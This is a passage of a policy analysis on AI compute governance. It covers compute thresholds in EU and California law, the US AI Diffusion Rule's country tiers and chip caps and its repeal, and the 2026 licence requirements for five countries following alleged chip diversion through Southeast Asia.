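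This benefit is limited because each legislature wrote its law for its own public. The EU defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market, so a harm confined to West Africa might not count. Uuk reports that when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about recent safety incidents, it asked where the EU had been affected. California requires developers' reports to list the languages a model supports, but it doesn't require developers to test for risks in each language. Enforcement could also harm companies abroad. AlgeriaTech, a local news site, warns Algerian companies that EU action against a provider could interrupt the service they depend on, though this doesn't seem to have happened yet.

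Governments outside the EU have little influence over these thresholds. EU member states commented on the Commission's guidelines through an official board, while everyone else could comment only in a one-month public consultation. In California, a state department must consider international standards and input from "governmental entities" when it reviews the definitions, but no foreign government has a formal role. Some governments are seeking a role elsewhere. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a call, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Norway is not an EU member and has no vote on the AI Act.

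### Threshold drift

The EU's threshold dates from 2023. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold then separated the very largest models from the rest. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that, by April 2026, tens of models were set to pass it within months. Bertuzzi adds that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, citing an internal note, that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

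As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold most affects developers behind the frontier. Frontier developers passed 10^25 FLOP years ago and have compliance departments. Developers who pass it now are more likely to be second-tier companies, including those in non-leading states, whose models are less capable relative to the frontier than GPT-4 was in 2023. If the price of a FLOP halved every two years, a 10^25 FLOP training run that costs $14 million now would cost $3.5 million in four years, and some university consortia could afford it.

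The right to contest the presumption should help these companies, since the Commission compares a model with the most advanced current ones. But each company would need to prepare a case, and each case would take up the time of a small office.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would relieve the followers, but it would also end the testing duties for their models, which may be the ones people in their home countries use most. Frequent changes would make planning harder for developers, who commit to a training run months ahead. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, but it can't change them itself.

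### Compute as a proxy for risk

Critics object to using training compute as a measure of danger. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American security policy is based on the false assumption that more training compute means more danger. They point to the Ukrainian military, which uses targeting and autonomy models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia chip. They also describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Systems like these would fall far below a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

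They also argue that small laboratories often can't afford the reports, secure facilities and outside evaluators that large companies can. In the Global South, they say, compute thresholds hold back local developers and force countries to depend on services from richer ones. The AI that does the most harm there may be imported surveillance software, which falls below every threshold.

Belfield (2024), citing Heim and Koessler among others, gives the usual defence of compute thresholds. Regulating capabilities would be more direct, but compute is known before training, so it can be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Developers below the threshold avoid the regulatory burden, and for those above it the cost of compliance is a small fraction of the cost of development. Belfield expected the threshold to apply to only a few companies, once or twice a year each,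 and to rise over time.

The Global South argument applies better to export quotas than to these three laws. None of them stops anyone from training a model, and a developer in Senegal with a small budget and no European customers has no obligations under them. The point about surveillance software is stronger, but it supports having other laws as well, since a compute threshold can't be expected to regulate face recognition. The EU's test also avoids some of the opposite error, which is covering models only because they used a lot of compute. A national weather service could train a forecasting model with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the Commission would still not classify it as one because it does only one thing.

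Cheaper training has weakened Belfield's claim about cost, at least in Europe. If testing, security and legal work cost a hypothetical $2 million, that would be 1.4% of the cost of renting compute for a training run at the American threshold and 14% at the EU's. The American laws still roughly fit Belfield's description, because their heavier duties apply only to companies with both a very expensive model and $500 million in revenue.

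Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, since capable models can stay below the threshold. Olmo 3.1 Think, the 32-billion-parameter model that matched the much larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks, would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Distillation widens the gap between a model's capability and its counted compute. A company could train a huge model, never release it, and sell a small one trained on its outputs. For the small model, the Commission would count the compute that produced those outputs but not the compute that trained the huge model. The same exclusion helps developers in non-leading states, who can distil an open-weight model without adding its training compute to their own total.

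Training compute has become an even weaker proxy for capability as models use more compute at inference. The EU total counts only compute used to improve a model before deployment. A user who lets the model reason for longer, or runs hundreds of copies on one problem, may get much better results without adding to that total. This requires more chips, so the same published model can be more capable in a large American data centre than on a rented server in Nairobi, even though its legal status is the same in both places.

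A regulator can correct for these errors only by testing models directly. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold allows this. It is also the best answer to Gupta and Reddie, who want regulators to rely on live tests of dangerous capabilities. To use this power, however, the Commission must find capable models that no developer has reported, possibly from companies in countries where it has few contacts, and a unit of 36 people may not find many.

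## Country tiers and caps on chip imports

Compute thresholds do not limit how many chips a developer can buy. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. For most countries, it set a country cap, a limit on the total chip performance that exporters may send to one country in a set period.

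The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the rule from the regulations. The caps therefore never stopped a shipment, but they remain the clearest attempt by any government to ration compute by country.

### The three tiers

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which lists 18 allies alongside the United States in the top tier: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could buy any number of chips for use there after signing a statement about how they would use them. They had to promise not to pass the chips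 on to buyers from other tiers without permission, or to rent them to such buyers for training the largest closed models. The tier included Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which hold the main foreign chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, Haiti and Somalia. As before, the bureau would normally refuse any licence for them, so a university in Haiti or Somalia faced the same presumption of refusal as a Chinese company.

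Every other country was in the middle tier. TecEx, a company that handles technology shipments, counts about 150 of them. They included India, Brazil, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and most of Africa. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which left out Austria, Poland and Portugal, among others.

Under the rule, whether a company needed a US licence depended on where it had its headquarters as well as where the chips were going. A Polish cloud company that wanted to build in Germany couldn't use Germany's exemption and needed a licence. A German company normally needed one to move its chips from Munich to Warsaw, even though both cities are in the EU's single market.

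### Caps, small orders and verified companies

Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. If each chip had twice the TPP of an H100, the country could have imported only about 25,000.

A buyer under the cap needed a licence for each purchase and had to submit a purchase order with the application. The bureau would normally approve applications until the licences for that country reached the cap, and refuse them after that. The rule didn't reserve a share for hospitals, universities or anyone else, so one large project could have used up the whole allowance. The importing country's government had no formal role in dividing it.

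That government could, however, get the cap raised by up to 100%. It would have to sign an arrangement aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States, according to the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Outside the embargoed countries, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the cap. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a firm couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But 30 unrelated buyers could together import as much in one year as the cap allowed their country over three years.

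Companies that wanted more could apply to become verified end users, which the bureau checks once and then allows to buy chips without a licence for each order. Universal status, open only to companies based in the top tier, let a company equip data centres in every country outside the embargoed group with one approval. The company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

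Companies from the middle tier could also get national status, but each approval covered only one country. An approved company could have up to 633 million TPP there in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s. The limit rose every quarter to reach 5.064 billion TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips belonging to either kind of verified company did not count towards the country's cap.

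To meet the security rules, verified companies needed server rooms without windows and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They also had to show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips.

Companies with national status also had to give the bureau a list of their customers and show that they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The guidelines also called for an arrangement between the company's government and Washington, and the bureau could revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement.

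### Closed model weights

*The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the rule as containing the first export controls on AI models. The controls covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and the bureau would normally refuse it if the recipient was based outside the top tier.

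Companies from top-tier countries could still move weights to their own secure data centres in most countries. An American developer, for example, could have run its best model on American-owned servers in Mumbai and let Indian customers use it over the internet, but the developer could not have given the weights to an Indian cloud company.

The control also covered models that foreigners made. If a company in São Paulo had trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to American rules, it would have needed a US licence to export its own model. It could have avoided this by publishing the weights, because open-weight models were exempt. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt,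 even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. This second exemption grew as open-weight models improved.

The Commerce Department later restricted access to models without using this rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that required licences before foreigners could use the two most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic.

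### What Poland could have imported

Poland shows how far apart these limits were. Its cap of 790 million TPP can be turned into a computing speed by dividing by the bit length of the numbers, here 16:

790 million TPP ÷ 16 ≈ 49 million trillion operations per second ≈ 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At 40% utilisation, this gives about 1.98 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so

10^26 FLOP ÷ (1.98 × 10^19 FLOP per second) ≈ 5.06 million seconds ≈ 59 days

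This assumes that one developer obtained Poland's entire allowance and linked the chips in a single cluster. That cluster could have completed a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 12 days, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken 19 months. A Polish developer could still have trained large models under the cap, but it would have stayed behind the frontier and fallen further behind as frontier runs got larger.

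For an American cloud company, the limit was 7% of its own AI compute. The five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 12 million H100-equivalents if the world total was 17.1 million. They averaged 2.4 million each, and the limit for a cloud company of that size would have been about 170,000.

| Buyer in Poland | Limit in H100s | Counted towards the cap | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
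|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer | 1,700 a year | No | 4.7 years |
| All ordinary licensed buyers together | 50,000 | Yes | 59 days |
| The same, after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | Yes | 29 days |
| One American cloud company of average size among the five | 170,000 | No | 17 days |
| One company with national status, by 2027 | 320,000 | No | 9 days |

The times assume that all the chips in a row work on one training run, and the first row assumes a single year's purchases. A company with national status could have installed 6.4 times as much computing power as all of Poland's ordinary licensed buyers together. If the five American companies had all qualified, they could together have installed about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 17 times the cap.

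Without special permission, verified companies could not use these chips to train a closed model above the weight-control threshold in Poland. Their larger allowances were mainly useful for running models and training smaller ones.

The number of chips in Poland would have depended more on which companies the bureau verified than on the cap, because the rule did not limit how many companies could obtain national status in one country. Without changing the rule, Washington could have let Poland build on a very large scale or held it to 50,000 H100s plus the small orders.

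### Who stood to gain and lose

American cloud companies would have gained an advantage over foreign rivals. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, universal status would have let Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep investing in most of the world without a licence for each project. The 7% limit favoured the biggest companies because it was a share of a company's worldwide computing power. A company would have needed about 710,000 H100s worldwide before 7% of them matched the cap for one country. A European cloud company with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 of them in Poland under its universal status, fewer than the small-order exception allowed any buyer.

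The rule would still have restricted these companies. An American company that wanted more than half of its chips abroad, or more than 7% in India, would have had to change its plans. Some of that investment would probably have gone to top-tier hosts such as Norway, Spain and Canada, where an American company only had to keep half of its compute at home.

Small buyers gained from the exception only if they had needed a licence before. Earlier rules already required one for chips going to countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, so a Vietnamese university could have ordered 1,000 H100s with less delay under the exception. The White House called the exception an improvement over the status quo, which was true for buyers like that university. A Brazilian university had not needed a licence before, so the exception only added paperwork for it.

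Middle-tier countries with ambitious plans and no previous licence requirement would have lost the most. They included Poland and Portugal, whose companies would have faced restrictions that competitors in Germany and Spain would not. India would have lost more in proportion to its population because the cap was the same for every country. It allowed one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people in India, compared with one for every eight in Iceland.

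The cap would probably have made little difference in the poorest countries for years, because very few buyers there could have afforded even the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order exception.

### The administration's reasons

The administration wanted to prevent hostile states and groups from using American chips to do harm. The preamble, partly reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites official assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. China was already under strict controls, but a Chinese company could get chips through smugglers or rent them in a third country. A worldwide licensing system would have given the bureau a record of large shipments and a reason to inspect their destinations.

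The Biden administration also wanted to decide where the most powerful AI would be built. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the bureau's press release that the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House added that the world's AI should run "on American rails". This aim explains the limits on friendly countries better than concern about smuggling does. A large data centre in Lisbon poses little risk of chip diversion, but Portugal is outside the group of countries where Washington wanted frontier training to happen.

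The bureau said it set the caps for three years so that companies could plan, and left later limits open because AI and the security situation were changing quickly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supported the underlying method, arguing in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that controlling compute is the most promising way to steer AI power towards America and its partners because every major AI company is short of compute.

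### Objections and replies

Foreign governments objected to the country tiers as well as the caps. On the day of the announcement, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a joint statement criticising the restrictions on some EU member states. They argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The White House described the top tier as places with strong technology protection and technology ecosystems aligned with American interests. This was a weak answer to European objections, because all 27 EU members apply the same regulation on exports of dual-use goods. National authorities do issue the licences and may enforce the regulation differently, but if enforcement was the concern, the administration could have published the standard it used to put Italy in the top tier and exclude Austria.

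The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objects that the cap would have limited most countries to a fraction of the computing power of one top American company. It compares the 50,000 chips allowed under the cap with the 100,000 in a single xAI data centre. The article calls the chips A100s, but its figure for the cap fits the H100. The comparison is fair for ordinary buyers but leaves out verified companies and small orders, which could have brought the national total far above 50,000. However, a country that relied on those routes would have had to accept American conditions on its own companies or American ownership of the chips.

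American companies complained that the rule would add paperwork and reduce their sales. TecEx quotes Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, who called it "one of the most destructive to ever hit the US technology industry" and accused the administration of extreme regulatory overreach. The administration replied that most chip orders were small enough to need no licence and that universal status would replace many separate applications. This addressed the complaint about paperwork but not the one about lost sales, since a cap that worked would have reduced sales to someone.

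The National Foreign Trade Council, an American trade association, supported the rule's security aim but criticized the process, saying the rule appeared to have been developed outside standard rulemaking procedures. The White House said it had consulted companies, members of Congress and foreign partners over the previous ten months. The bureau also gave the public four months to comment, but only after issuing the rule, and the comment period ended on the day companies had to start complying.

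*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the think tank CSIS, argues that the rule would have widened the scope of chip controls. Controls that had once covered China and a few other countries would have determined who could import chips, how many, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. Countries that had never been targets would have had to plan their AI industries around decisions in Washington.

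A country subject to a cap might have looked for another supplier. The rule discouraged this by barring verified companies from using advanced Chinese chips, and in 2025 Chinese firms had few to spare for export. The risk to American sales would have grown as Chinese production increased, and would have been greatest among ordinary buyers who had reached the cap, since they could not buy more American chips anyway.

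### From suspension to repeal

On 13 May 2025 the bureau announced it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In a statement quoted by Kharon, which analyses sanctions and trade risks, the bureau also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

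Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a simpler replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The old rule's text was still in the regulations, and Pillsbury, a law firm, writes that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office, the GAO, whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) addressed the question in May 2026.

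The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". The repeal ended the worldwide tiers and caps, and the bureau went back to requiring licences for particular countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau also removed the control on model weights but kept two parts of the rule. One is an exception that lets private companies ship chips for manufacturing and storage without a licence. The other is the bureau's claim of authority over foreign-made advanced chips that depend on American technology, wherever they are going.

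### Forecast and observed effects

The number of chips Poland or India would have lost and the gains to American cloud companies and top-tier hosts are all forecasts. They depend on demand that might not have appeared and on approvals the bureau never had to grant or refuse.

American partners and allies did protest the rule. The Trump administration had a political interest in describing its predecessor's rule as a diplomatic failure, but Morrison Foerster also reports the protests, and the European Commission's statement is on record. The rule also caused eighteen months of legal uncertainty, which probably led to some legal fees and made companies more cautious, but burdened them far less than enforcement would have.

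Changes in investment are harder to attribute to the rule. Buyers in capped countries had four months to order chips before the licence requirement began, but Nvidia was releasing a new generation of chips at the same time, so either could explain a rise in orders in early 2025. Similarly, a company that postponed a data centre in Warsaw that winter might have been waiting for a grid connection rather than reacting to the rule.

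The clearest sign of a change is in the Gulf. The United States and the United Arab Emirates presented their plan for the Abu Dhabi campus in the same month that the bureau suspended the rule. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the finished site would hold 20 million H100-equivalents, 400 times the country cap. The rule didn't forbid a site of that size, because it didn't limit the number of verified companies, but filling the site by 2027 would have taken the full allowances of about 63 companies with national status. Construction may run past 2027, and the bureau had not set limits for later years. The timing suggests that suspending the rule made the plan easier to announce, but it doesn't show that the plan would otherwise have failed.

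Suspending the caps did not initially spread compute more evenly. The American share of newly supplied AI compute was still rising in the first half of 2026. This is an early result, because large data centres take years to build.

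## Export licences for individual countries and the deals attached to them

With the country caps gone, the US government controls chip exports mainly through individual licences. Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to about 50 countries, including five that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in November 2026. Most buyers in these countries wait for a decision on each order. A few rich governments have instead negotiated large approvals in return for investment and security promises.

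### How a licence works

The company sending the chips normally applies for the licence. For an order from Malaysia, this might be a server maker in Taiwan or a distributor in Singapore. The application names the buyer, the final user, the quantity and the purpose. Officials look at who owns the buyer and whether the order makes sense for its business. For example, they would have reason to question an order for 5,000 chips from a trading company with six employees and no data centre.

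The bureau shares applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, more senior officials take up the case. The government is supposed to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, but that limit excludes time spent waiting for missing documents, inspecting the buyer or seeking assurances from the buyer's government. A buyer can therefore wait much longer than 90 days, depending partly on how quickly its own government responds.

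An approval usually comes with conditions, which can be detailed. Under the terms published in January for some chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. A licence for a Malaysian buyer wouldn't need the same terms, but the bureau can also limit quantity and customers in that case.

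The controls still apply after the chips are delivered. A licence covers named parties and a stated use, so a Malaysian company that later wants to sell its chips to a Thai one needs US approval for the re-export. The November rule also covers transfers within a country, such as a sale to another local company. These restrictions make chips worse collateral, because a bank that seizes them from a bankrupt borrower can't sell them to just any buyer.

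### Where chips need a licence

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security released the text. It added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion is the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to a prohibited one. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

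Buyers had almost no time to stock up. The AI Diffusion Rule had given exporters four months to prepare, but for this requirement Morrison Foerster describe only a conditional 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already on their way. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the requirement applies in the meantime.

The rule also restored an older licence requirement. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened chip controls that the United States had first aimed mainly at China. They came to cover three of the bureau's country groups: D:1, for national security concerns; D:4, for concerns about missile technology; and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that the requirement leaves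 out countries that are also in groups A:5 or A:6, which contain American partners. Israel is one of these. At the start of 2025, the remaining places were:

| Region | Places in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 |
|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | Bahrain, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, the United Arab Emirates, Yemen |
| Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Russia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
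| Elsewhere in Asia | Afghanistan, Cambodia, China, Laos, Macau, Mongolia, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe |
| The Americas | Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

The bureau can move countries between groups, so the list changes from time to time. Companies in some listed countries, such as Saudi Arabia, can hope for an approval, while those in embargoed countries usually can't.

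India, Poland and Kenya are on neither list. An ordinary buyer doesn't need a licence just for being located there, but it may need one if its parent company is Chinese or it plans to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

The exemption for American buyers covers only the five new countries, so an American cloud company still needs a licence to send chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi.

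The rule may also affect chip designers in non-leading states. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is based in a place where advanced chips need a licence. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for use outside data centres could have more trouble getting it manufactured in Taiwan, even if it never buys an AI chip.

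### Two buyers in Malaysia

Suppose two companies in the Malaysian state of Johor, one Malaysian and the other owned by an American parent, each finish a data centre in January 2027 and order 10,000 H100s. Each has borrowed $150 million at 8% interest and spent it on the building, and expects to pay $300 million for the chips. Each can rent out its chips for 70% of the hours in a year, at a price per chip that starts at $2 an hour and falls by 20% a year as better chips appear.

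The American-owned company doesn't need a licence. Its seller has to report the shipment, and the chips can go in at once. The Malaysian company's seller applies for a licence, which takes six months in this example.

| | American-owned company | Malaysian company |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Rental income over five years | $369 million | $330 million |
| Interest on the empty building | None | $6 million |

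The wait costs the Malaysian company about $45 million, or 10% of its planned investment, though it might recover some of this by paying less for the chips in July. If the licence took six weeks, the loss would be about $12 million. These figures are invented, but real licence delays cause losses in the same way, and the size of the loss depends much more on how long the decision takes than on any paperwork.

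A bank lending to the Malaysian company also has to consider that the bureau might refuse the licence or attach conditions that exclude some customers. Because of this uncertainty, the bank may wait for the approval before releasing any money, or charge more for the loan. The American-owned company doesn't have this problem, so it can promise customers a delivery date.

Customers in Malaysia may lose less than the Malaysian company does. A hospital that needs 50 chips can rent them from the American-owned site, perhaps at the same price. Malaysia would still have the compute, but more of the profits would go abroad, and companies subject to US government orders would own more of the machines.

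Some Malaysian companies could benefit. A landlord can lease a building to an American company that brings its own chips, since the exemption depends on who buys the chips, not who owns the building. Cloud companies from allied countries such as Japan and Germany need a licence in Johor, just as Malaysian ones do.

### The evidence of diversion

The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 250,000 chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

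At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026. They found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips. The finding also suggests that chips don't always end up at a shipment's declared destination, though it doesn't show where these chips went.

On 24 November, the bureau put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send to listed companies. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the three entries under Malaysia were added because of a "significant risk" that the companies were involved in diverting advanced hardware. A listing is an official finding of risk with legal effects, but it does not require a conviction.

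Some of the reported conduct is remote use of chips rather than smuggling. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba would have used those chips remotely, without their leaving Malaysia. This would have served the same customer as smuggling, but it raises a different legal question, and a total such as $7.5 billion is hard to interpret unless it separates the two.

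Juniewicz found a gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, which supports the case against Malaysia independently of Megaspeed. The gap covers the whole country and doesn't identify a company, so it is a better reason to inspect Malaysian shipments more closely than to suspect any particular buyer.

The evidence is much weaker for some of the other countries. Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore and subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so the case is a reason for including all four, but it doesn't explain why Brazil was included.

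Politics probably influenced the timing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. President Trump was also leaving for a meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, and has often acted on technology before such meetings. Unusually, the bureau's press release states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. None of this disproves the evidence of diversion, but it gives the five governments grounds to ask how Washington chose them.

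A licence for the whole country is also poorly targeted. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary a year earlier, the Republican senator Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" but proposed more targeted measures. The United States could help Malaysia identify the real owners of new data-centre companies, and chipmakers could add software that detects when a chip has moved. Chips with this software could get faster customs clearance. These measures would burden honest Malaysian buyers less than a licence does, but they would take time to build and someone would have to check that they worked.

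The best argument for the licence is that it makes the seller explain an order before the chips leave. Once 5,000 chips have disappeared from a warehouse, investigators can punish the company but may not recover the chips. But this argument also applies to American-owned buyers, which are exempt. Washington has more power over an American parent company and may reasonably expect it to be more careful, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage that has little to do with diversion.

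### How Southeast Asian governments responded

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia also asked Washington how the licences would work and when its data centres could still provide services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for guidance and support for companies dealing with the licences.

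After the Entity List decision, Malaysia's investment agency set out to advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services, in effect helping to enforce an American blacklist. The United States had listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry replied that its records showed no such company operating data centres there. Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

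Malaysia had tried to avoid this. In July 2025 it announced that trade in high-end American AI chips would require a permit, and Cotton credited Malaysian officials in his letter for their crackdown. Shortly before the November rule, the trade ministry was also checking with customs officers whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia. This cooperation may have helped in private talks, but it did not keep Malaysia off the list. American officials could argue that the crackdown had come too late or caught too little.

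Two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Defending the country's reputation, the government added that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Singapore earns much of its income from trade and finance, so a label of high diversion risk could do damage well beyond data centres.

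Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared and didn't want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their investments.

All four governments have reasons to avoid a confrontation. Under the rule, the United States will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Import restrictions could hurt factories and farms that have nothing to do with AI. A government might therefore accept the loss of some data centres to protect the rest of its exports.

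### Early effects and predictions

Malaysia has a lot of investment to lose. AsiaOne reports nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment there since 2021. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment that the government approved, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). These figures count approvals, and many of the data centres haven't been built yet. Of the 117 approved projects, 55 were operating in November.

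The clearest early sign of trouble came before the rule. On 13 November, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia, according to banking executives. The lenders may have expected the new controls, but they may also have worried about the smuggling investigation or an oversupply of data centres. Since the halt came first, it doesn't show what effect the licence requirement itself had.

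Most statements about the effects are predictions. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital hadn't left but had become more selective, and that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find money. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) predicts much the same and reports that investors were already asking about financing and returns. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project predicted that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

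That last figure is less alarming than it sounds. The manager explained that operators had signed contracts for more electricity than they needed to lock in the price, and had reserved half of it for Chinese clients they expected to find. Some of the capacity that isn't built might not have been built anyway. The estimate also comes from one unnamed person and combines the effects of the licence requirement and the separate rule on Chinese tenants.

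According to people in the industry, data centres with existing customers and a wider range of services may avoid the most severe effects, since many of them run social media and online shops. A Malaysian company with American customers and its chips already installed might notice little until it wants to expand.

The United States may change its rules again before anyone can measure their effects. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that American lawmakers wanted to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. A lender deciding in December 2026 had to consider both the current rules and how they might change.

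### The chip agreements with the Gulf states

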